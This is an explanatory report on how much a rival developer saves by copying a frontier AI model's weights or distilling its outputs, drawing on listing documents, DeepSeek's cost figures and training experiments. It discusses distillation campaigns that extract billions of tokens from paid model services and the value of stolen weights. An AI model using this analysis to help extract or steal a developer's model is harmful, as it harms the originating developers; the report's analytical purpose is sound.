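# How Much Copied Weights or Distilled Outputs of a Frontier AI Model Save a Rival Developer

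## What can be copied from an AI model and what counts as a saving

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, which make up the model together with the code that runs them. Most leading companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Customers send requests and receive text, which is the model's output.

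A rival can copy a frontier AI model by obtaining its weights, or it can collect the model's outputs in bulk and train its own model on them. Developers call this second method distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. In this report, the originator is the company that built the copied model, and the recipient is the company that obtains its weights or outputs, lawfully or not.

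Sources disagree about the size of the gain. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the three US agencies warned in September 2026 that distillation lets Chinese companies close the gap without a frontier developer's research, computing and electricity costs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) similarly says that copying takes "a fraction of the time" and "a fraction of the cost" of independent work. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, considers the benefit real but not crucial. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a weak guess of a several-fold saving in computing, short of tenfold. These statements can all be true, since even a third of the cost is "a fraction of the cost".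 Interpreting any figure requires knowing which work the copy replaced and what the recipient could have done without it.

### How a developer builds a model

To build a model, developers and the workers they hire first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described costlier kinds of data in testimony to the US Senate, including carefully chosen examples that people write by hand, ratings that compare one answer with another, and synthetic data, meaning text that an AI model wrote.

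*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for less than half of a company's R&D spending on compute. The paper lists the earlier uses of the company's chips: trials at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas that may fail, and whole models that are never released.

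The final training run starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers turn it into one through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself and is rewarded for good attempts, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Developers alternate these methods with evaluation, in which they test what the model can do and how it misbehaves, until they are satisfied with the results. At deployment, they connect the model to a chat interface, filters and tools, and from then on they need chips to answer every customer request.

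*Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such run in unusual detail, though for a model far smaller than the frontier ones. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training and its later add-on stages took about 47 days, leaving about nine for post-training and testing. Testing used a larger share of the computing during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers to test questions.

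The $2.75 million leaves out everything that happened before day one, as well as the cost of having other models write synthetic training text. The 56 days of training amount to roughly 1.4 million GPU-hours. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the team used "millions of GPU hours" on a supercomputer and on donated cloud credits to generate synthetic data. The chips differ, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but generating the data may well have taken as much computing as the training did. A developer that buys its synthetic text from a rival's paid service shifts that computing to the rival's machines.

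### Outputs, weights and know-how

A recipient that collects a model's outputs can use them as training data, in place of some of the examples it would otherwise commission from experts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, suggests that this may be the main attraction, because a model costs far less than human specialists and gives much of the same quality. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, points out that the recipient can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. How capable the student model becomes depends partly on the number of outputs and partly on the computing available to train on them, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body.

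Outputs help less with the later stages. The Zyphra author says they are mostly starting material for supervised fine-tuning and the stage just before it, while the large jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that in reinforcement learning the student has to learn from its own attempts, that generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them. So the recipient still needs a base model, from its own pre-training or someone else's, and still has to pay for reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. Toner told the Senate that distillation can "accelerate or skip certain phases" of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model.

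Weights replace much more. Whoever holds them has the model's abilities without the team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner thinks went into training it, and can modify the model or train it further. In principle, the recipient can skip the data work, the experiments, pre-training and post-training. The recipient still needs chips to run the model, and Dave Banerjee, in a forum post, doubts that a state without the originator's scale could undercut the originator on price.

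Weights are also harder to use without the accompanying code, and estimates of how much harder vary widely. In one answer in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing*, the estimate ranges from many person-months of work to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the design is new. The writer considers this case unrealistic because a thief who reaches the weights could probably also take important parts of the code.

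Know-how is the hardest of these assets to define. It includes training code, recipes for mixing data, and the results of experiments, including failed ones. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that it is spread across documents, messages, test systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Toner cites a 2023 case in which an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.

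Know-how can replace experiments, which account for most of the spending on computing, according to Denain and Wu. They reason that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. Know-how doesn't replace any of the pre-training, though it may make a run more efficient. According to Epoch AI, a follower that understood every innovation in a new model on its release day would still have to start a training run lasting, say, three months, during which the leaders would move on.

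Know-how also matters most for a recipient that wants to build the next model, not just match the current one. A recipient can learn a model's architecture from its weights but, in Banerjee's view, little else about the research behind it, unless the originator trained the model on its own internal documents. Distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so the *International AI Safety Report* concludes that it cannot directly advance the state of the art. A student can still surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. But Anthropic also had Opus's weights and everything its researchers knew.

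### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation once had a narrower meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a student model to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every label it knows, which they called soft targets. The ratios among the wrong answers carry information about how the teacher generalises. For example, a good image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot".

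Because most of the list is close to zero, they first flattened it. If the network's raw score for label i is zᵢ, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Take invented scores of 10 for the BMW, 4 for the garbage truck and 0 for the carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7, 0.25 and 0.005 percent, and a student would learn next to nothing from the last two. At T = 5 they are about 70, 21 and 9 percent, so the student can see the ranking.

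The effect was large on a standard set of handwritten digits. A big network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the big one's soft targets, it made 74. In another trial, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test after they adjusted a single number to correct its bias against answering "3".

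A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks one. A paid service generally returns only the chosen tokens. Lambert therefore says that distillation in the 2015 sense is not possible through such a service, and Epoch AI calls the current use of the word inaccurate. A rival can still use the answers for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *SODA* (2026) writes this as minimising −log q(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer y to the prompt x. At each step, the student learns which token the teacher chose, but not the probabilities the teacher gave to the other tokens.

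A student model that imitates a teacher's sessions also practises only in situations the teacher reached. In use, its own small mistakes carry it into situations its training never covered, and the errors compound. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studies this problem in small models that learn to operate a web browser from a closed teacher. On-policy distillation, in which the student makes the attempts and the teacher scores them token by token, addresses the problem but needs the teacher's probabilities. The study instead had the teacher rewrite the student's failed steps. With plain fine-tuning on those rewrites, most of the training signal came from the teacher's wording and only a few percent from the corrected actions. Having the teacher write its corrections in the student's style, together with a changed training objective, brought gains of about 5.5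 to 10.7 percentage points over imitation and other baselines, so a student can evidently learn more from text alone than the standard method allows.

Anyone with the weights can read every probability, so none of these limits apply to them. Experiments that gave the student model the teacher's probabilities are therefore poor evidence of what an outsider can extract through a paid service.

### The saving as a fraction

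A usable definition of the saving is

saving = 1 − (cost of acquiring + cost of adapting + cost of checking) / (cost of building independently)

Acquiring covers the price of the outputs, or of the intrusion that yields the weights. Adapting covers all the training and engineering the recipient still has to do. Checking covers testing whether the copy works and what else it inherited. The saving can be negative, because a copy that needs enough repair costs more than an original.

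In a hypothetical example, independent development would cost a developer $1,000 million. If it copies another model's outputs instead, it pays $50 million for the outputs, $500 million for its own pre-training and post-training, and $50 million for checking. The saving is 1 − 600/1,000, or 40 percent. The percentage saved on the same project can differ when measured in units other than money.

| Measure | Building independently | Copying outputs | Saving |
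|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1,000 million | $600 million | 40% |
| Computing | 300 million GPU-hours | 210 million GPU-hours | 30% |
| Calendar time | 20 months | 16 months | 20% |

Here the copied outputs reduce spending the most, because they replaced hired experts and staff time, which use few chips. They reduce calendar time the least. Every stage adds to the total cost, but stages overlap in time, so skipping data work that would have run alongside something slower does not make the project finish sooner. Pre-training still takes months, and reinforcement learning has to wait for it. A recipient with usable weights might see the reverse, saving most of the time but spending heavily on chips to run the model. Copying also cannot begin until the original model exists, so even a very fast copier starts out behind.

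The fraction is a fair comparison only when both routes produce equally good models. If the copy is weaker than the original, the denominator should be the cost of independently building a model only as good as the copy. That cost is lower than the original's, so using the original's cost overstates the saving.

### Compared with what

In 2026 hardly any developer starts from nothing, because anyone can download open-weight models for free, and some are strong. Suppose the recipient in the example could have started from one of them and lawfully reached the same level for $750 million. Against that baseline, its $600 million copy saves 20 percent, half the earlier figure. Using the best lawful alternative as the baseline shows how much difference the copying made to this recipient. Starting from nothing is also a legitimate baseline, but it shows how much work the copy embodies.

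Developers can also lawfully distill from some models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, pre-trained its model Inkling independently but started its supervised fine-tuning on text from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. A company with that option benefits from a closed model's outputs only to the extent that the closed model is a better teacher. In February 2026, Lambert thought this advantage was large for agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, and small for mathematics, where there were already "plenty of places to distill from".

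Some know-how is also freely available. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that took seven months or less and knew only high-level details of the design when it came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The team's program scored 80.3 percent on a common measure, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the computing. Even a follower that develops its model independently starts out knowing that it can be done.

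How far free models lag the frontier roughly limits how long a copy stays valuable. On Epoch AI's composite of benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so within a year of a rival copying today's best model, others may be able to download a comparable one for free. The lag for free models is probably somewhat longer than this average, since companies such as Alibaba keep their best models closed.

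This baseline is also flawed because the free models, the lawful alternative to copying, may already contain copied work. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but finds it unclear how much they gain. If copying did improve the free models, one more developer that copies will appear to save little because earlier ones saved a lot. The saving could therefore be small for a single developer but large for all the followers together.

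## Developers' accounts: where the cost of a frontier model lies

To estimate what a copy saves, we need to know what the original cost, and few developers publish that. The best evidence comes from companies that go public, because they have to publish their accounts first. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. Their listing documents give their spending on development compute, which is the computing used to build models rather than serve customers.

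Both companies also release most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate what the final training runs cost and compare the two amounts. They added an earlier OpenAI estimate from their research group, Epoch AI. The last two columns below follow from their totals and percentages.

| Company | Period | Development compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
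| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The OpenAI row rests on weaker evidence than the other two. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, it comes from media reporting, not from the company's financial records.

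### From operations to dollars

The listing documents give total spending but not the cost of any single run. Denain and Wu therefore began with the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted them into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The product of the terms in brackets is the number of operations a chip performs in an hour. Dividing the total number of operations by that product gives GPU-hours, and multiplying by the rental price gives the cost in dollars. They took the peak speed to be 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. They put utilisation, the fraction of that peak a developer achieves in practice, at 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The rental price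 ranged from $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

Within these ranges, a run at 15 percent utilisation and $3.00 an hour costs 4.7 times as much as the same run at 35 percent and $1.50. To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of the inputs. Each draw used the same utilisation and price for all the models, because they took both to reflect market conditions, so an error in either does not average out across models. Reinforcement learning is harder to price, because the model spends much of the time generating answers and the chips do less work per second. Denain and Wu put utilisation there at 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix.

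The study gives no error ranges for its three headline percentages. For final runs to make up half of the spending, they would have to cost about five times the estimate at OpenAI, four times at Z.ai and a little over twice at MiniMax. The conclusion that final runs were a minority of spending therefore looks safe for OpenAI and Z.ai and likely for MiniMax.

Several smaller problems push the percentages in different directions. Companies pay for computing some months before a model comes out, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, but that lag is only a reasonable guess. Z.ai's total covers computing services it bought from others, not its own hardware, so the true share of its final runs is probably below 12.3 percent. MiniMax's total conflicts with a separate Epoch AI breakdown, which puts the company's spending on development compute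 at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. The total here is $141 million, even though it covers those nine months plus the quarter before. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax's share is also too high.

The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to think between runs. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

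### What finished weights save

A rival that had obtained the weights of every model OpenAI released in 2024 would have saved at least $480 million by skipping the final training runs, about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development compute that year. At most, it would also have saved the cost of all the experiments that led to those models.

The accounts put only a loose limit on that second amount. The other $4.5 billion includes basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and early work on models that came out in 2025 or later. A thief who took the 2024 models would not have gained the benefit of all that. If *a* is the fraction of the $4.5 billion that really served the 2024 models, then

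saving in computing = 9.6% + *a* × 90.4%

The weights save 32 percent if *a* is a quarter, 55 percent if it is a half, and 77 percent if it is three quarters. OpenAI has not published *a* and may not know it, since one experiment can inform several models.

A single year's total also leaves out the experiments from 2023 and before that the 2024 models drew on. This omission is probably smaller than the opposite error, which is counting work for future models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. When spending grows that fast, the amount spent in a year on future models exceeds the amount spent earlier on work that the year's own models used.

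Even the lower bound may overstate the saving. The $480 million paid for all of the year's final training runs, so a thief who took one model would save only that model's share. It is also what OpenAI spent, and a rival that trained a similar model a year later might have spent less because of better methods and cheaper chips. And the figure doesn't subtract the costs of acquiring, adapting and checking the copy.

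Which end of the range is more relevant depends on what the recipient wants. A company that only wants to run the model doesn't need to repeat the experiments that produced it, so it saves their whole cost. A company that wants to build a successor would have to repeat many of them, because it could learn little from the weights about what OpenAI's researchers had learned, and its saving would be closer to a tenth. A company with only the outputs still has to pay for its own final training run, so any saving has to come mainly from the other nine tenths, or from data and staff.

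The lower bound is even smaller as a share of research spending, because computing is only part of that spending. According to audited accounts reported by Zitron in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, 64 percent of that went on computing, including 6 percent on the final runs. The remaining $2.8 billion presumably went largely on staff, and a recipient of the weights would avoid some of that expense too.

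### Whether followers experiment less

If experiments cost so much more than final runs, a company that follows the leading developers should be able to skip many experiments. It can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours, train on a stronger model's outputs or study how that model behaves. Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to spend a larger share of their development compute on final runs than OpenAI does.

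MiniMax fits the prediction, but it is unclear whether Z.ai does. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, each with wide error bars, are not enough to show whether the prediction holds. They add that MiniMax's higher share is consistent with its large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Claude.

Even the half of the evidence that fits is open to doubt. About 40 percent of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs comes from one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Its estimated cost has a median of $18 million and a 90 percent interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with an interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent, and the difference from Z.ai disappears.

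Denain and Wu point out that that figure is too low, because they excluded Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but could not exclude its experiments from the denominator. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the development compute, the corrected share would be about 18 percent. But Claude does not generate video, so distilling it can hardly explain any part of the higher share that comes from Hailuo.

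Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* draws a different conclusion from the same accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying ideas from the leaders has evidently not removed the need for experiments. That is true, but the split in spending doesn't show how many experiments copying let them avoid. Suppose a developer working alone would spend $20 million on final runs and $180 million on experiments. If copying halves the spending on experiments, final runs rise from 10 to 18 percent of the total. If the developer then spends the $90 million it saved on different experiments, the share returns to 10 percent, although copying was worth just as much. Copying could also lower the share by making a cheaper final run good enough.

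So the ratio is a poor measure of how much copying saves. A better test would compare what one company spent on models of similar quality before and after it began copying.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most widely quoted price for a strong model is $5.6 million, for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. The number comes from a short calculation in DeepSeek's technical report on the model:

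| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek writes in the same report that the total covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The total also leaves out staff costs and, it seems, the cost of building the teacher model, an early internal version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 that supplied some of V3's post-training examples.

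The $5.6 million is therefore comparable with the final-run column in the table of the three companies, not with any developer's total budget. If V3's final run took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of its development compute, as the final runs did at those companies, the total was between about $25 million and $58 million. This range is only an illustration, because DeepSeek has not published its own ratio. But it shows that two correct cost figures for the same model can differ tenfold if one covers only the final run and the other covers all development compute.

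V3 also allows a rough check of Denain and Wu's formula, because DeepSeek reported both the GPU-hours and the size of the run. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter per training token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek trained it in FP8, a low-precision number format for which Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, the formula gives $4.8 million for pre-training, against the $5.3 million in DeepSeek's report. With those two inputs at the ends of their ranges, it gives $2.6 million and $12 million. The formula seems sound, though an estimate for a company that doesn't report its GPU-hours could easily be off by a factor of two.

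DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it put the cost of this extra training at $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at the same $2 an hour. R1-Zero, a trial version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 of those hours. Producing examples for fine-tuning took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. The extra training cost about 5 percent as much as V3's $5.6 million. The smaller figure is more relevant to a recipient of weights, because it is roughly what DeepSeek spent to add reasoning to a base model it already had. But it applies only if the recipient knows the method, and it again excludes the cost of finding that method.

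The NSA, CISA and FBI object to the $5.6 million figure for a different reason. Their September 2026 advisory calls it "misleading" because it excludes the "true cost" of data that DeepSeek acquired by distilling American models. "True cost" could mean what DeepSeek paid for the outputs or what it would have cost to produce equally good data without them.

Paying for the outputs would probably add little to the $5.6 million. The agencies say that six Chinese companies together extracted billions of tokens, so ten billion output tokens is a generous guess for DeepSeek alone. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists late-2026 prices of $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for the more powerful Fable 5.1. At those prices, ten billion tokens would cost $100,000 to $500,000, or 2 to 9 percent of the $5.6 million. The text of the requests would add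 a smaller charge.

Producing equivalent data could cost far more, since it might require paying expert writers or developing a model good enough to act as the teacher. On this reading, the agencies have a point, because DeepSeek's GPU-hours don't show what V3 would have cost without American models.

It is less clear how much copied data went into the run that cost $5.6 million. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have in mind the updated versions of both models released later in 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time for the original versions. DeepSeek says in *Nature* that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's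 models that it had not deliberately collected.

### Computing, staff and data

Copied outputs can replace data and staff time as well as computing. The Epoch AI breakdown comes closest to showing how much developers spend on each. It uses the two Chinese listing documents and, for Anthropic, figures that the news site The Information reported near the end of 2025. The percentages below are shares of total expenses.

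| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan to Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | counted under staff | 27% | 15% |

Development compute is the largest expense in every column. Staff costs are about a third as large at MiniMax and two fifths as large at Z.ai. Someone who obtained finished weights would avoid part of both expenses but would still have to pay for all the computing that serves customers, which already made up more than a quarter of Anthropic's total expenses.

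The breakdown does not list data separately. Payments to outside firms for text or expert examples presumably fall under other costs, in which case they made up at most 27 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 15 percent of Z.ai's. Synthetic data would count as computing, and the people who select and clean text would count as staff. Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret for a company that distils other models, because its data budget might be small as a result of the copying. Outsiders therefore know least about data, the cost that distillation replaces most directly.

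Newer accounts report much larger costs but give no more detail on this point. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public, on October 26, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports from that filing that compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year were nearly four times as high as a year earlier. According to Sacra, an amendment in November reported $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives a figure of $433 million for all of 2023.

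This expense combines computing for development with computing for customers. In 2025, by the reported figures, development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's computing budget. At the same share, development would account for about $11 billion of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue grew thirteenfold over the year while computing costs grew about fourfold, so serving customers has likely taken a larger share, and the real amount for development is probably lower. If final runs were again a tenth of development compute, they would have cost about $1 billion. This estimate uses one ratio from an earlier year and another from a different company, so it indicates only the rough scale.

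Computing has also become a larger part of Anthropic's total costs. It was 53 percent of operating expenses in the second quarter, based on the $5.6 billion that Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and 56 percent in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives two reasons for caution about the third-quarter figure. Total expenses that quarter included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, which are unrelated to building models. Anthropic had also bought much of its computing on short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term deals. Sacra puts the short-term purchases at $5 billion. Paying more per chip-hour raises a model's recorded cost without improving the model, so a rival with cheaper chips would save less by copying it than the accounts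 suggest.

OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 similarly don't separate experiments from final training runs. Zitron reports $19.18 billion in research and development expenses, two and a half times the amount for 2024. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion of this, which Zitron believes was mostly for training models. Another $6.05 billion in payments to Microsoft counted as cost of revenue, which would include serving customers. Epoch AI, working from other reports, thinks OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between development and customers, but it doesn't separate experiments from final runs either. The two accounts are compatible, since Microsoft wasn't OpenAI's only supplier and spending doesn't directly measure chips in use.

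Calendar time is even harder to work out from developers' accounts than the cost of data. DeepSeek's 2.8 million GPU-hours would take about 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips, but the experiments before that could have taken three months or two years. Running ten experiments at once costs about the same in computing as running them one after another, but it takes much less time, so a rival who copied the result would save far less time.

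## Training experiments: how much a stronger model's outputs replace

Researchers can train the same model with and without a stronger model's outputs and compare the results. This comes closer to showing what a developer would have spent without copying than company accounts, which record only actual spending. Most published experiments use 2024 and 2025 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the frontier models of 2026. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which training stages a stronger model's outputs can replace than of how much they save at the frontier.

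### One model trained in two ways

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the cleanest comparison in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other was trained only to imitate about 800,000 selected examples that DeepSeek had generated with R1, a much larger model.

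| Test (percent correct) | Own reinforcement learning | Imitating R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, easier contest problems | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The copy trained to imitate R1 scored higher than the other copy on every test. It closed 78 percent of the gap between the other copy's score and R1's on AIME, and 43 percent of the gap on GPQA Diamond.

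DeepSeek did not publish the GPU-hours for either copy. But R1's fine-tuning examples, apparently the same 800,000 used to train the copies, took 5,000 GPU-hours and cost only $10,000. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about twenty times as many GPU-hours. A recipient that collects R1's answers avoids most of the reinforcement learning and the research behind it. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a research survey, calls this skipped research the most underrated benefit of distillation.

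The comparison may slightly overstate the advantage of imitation, because the copy trained by reinforcement learning started from a bare base model and DeepSeek was using an early version of the method. According to the same survey, the French developer Mistral reached 73.6 percent on AIME 2024 with its model Magistral, using reinforcement learning alone. Magistral is a different model, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a better training method might have narrowed the 26-point gap on AIME.

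DeepSeek also gave the same 800,000 examples to students of other sizes:

| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

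The students were all trained on the same outputs, so the differences in their results come from their base models. The smallest student kept most of the ability on MATH-500 but lost well over half of the AIME score. Size isn't the only factor, since Meta's Llama has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen student but did about equally well. A recipient with a weak base model therefore gets much less from the same outputs, and a better base model requires more or better pre-training.

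But weak base models may also gain the most from a stronger model's outputs, because reinforcement learning can fail on them. In early trials on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. A different 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, did improve with reinforcement learning and reached 22.3 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs.

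### What a recipient loses by seeing only text

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, measured how useful the teacher's probabilities are for training a student. They first trained a student with 8 billion parameters to imitate text from larger Qwen3 models. They then trained one copy of that student with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Further GPU-hours |
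|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | none |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the further training cost about $3,600 instead of $36,000. The usual explanation, also given in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), is that the teacher scores every token the student generates, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long.

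The Qwen team also found that on-policy distillation let the student solve problems it had failed in all of 64 tries, while reinforcement learning did not. This evidence is thin because the gain was only one problem on each 30-problem contest. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent on AIME 2025.

The 1,800 hours don't include the earlier imitation or anything Alibaba spent on the teachers. The comparison also covers only mathematics and programming. Even so, the difference is tenfold, so these omissions would have to be large to eliminate it.

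An outsider that sees only the teacher's text can't use this lower-compute method, because it lacks the teacher's probabilities. It can reach the first row of the table by imitation, but going further requires reinforcement learning, which in this experiment took ten times the computing and produced lower scores. Someone holding the teacher's weights can use any of the three methods, so stolen weights would have value even to a developer that used the model only as a teacher and never ran it for customers.

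Some methods partly substitute for the missing probabilities. Ishmam and Marino had the teacher rewrite a student's failed steps. Microsoft's GAD, which the 2026 survey describes, trains another model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's and uses that model's output in place of the teacher's scores. Both methods need only text from the teacher, but the recipient still has to generate the student's attempts and, with GAD, train the extra model.

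Leading developers in 2026 use on-policy distillation mainly to combine their own models, according to Hugging Face, so heavy use of it isn't evidence of copying. They use reinforcement learning to train separate specialists from one base model, for example in mathematics and programming, and then distil them into a single student. DeepSeek trained V4 this way, and Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers are usually the same size as the student.

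### How much text, and from which teacher

Training on a small amount of text from a stronger model can raise a model's math scores. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. It reached 56.7 percent when the researchers also extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, but that further gain did not come from Gemini's outputs.

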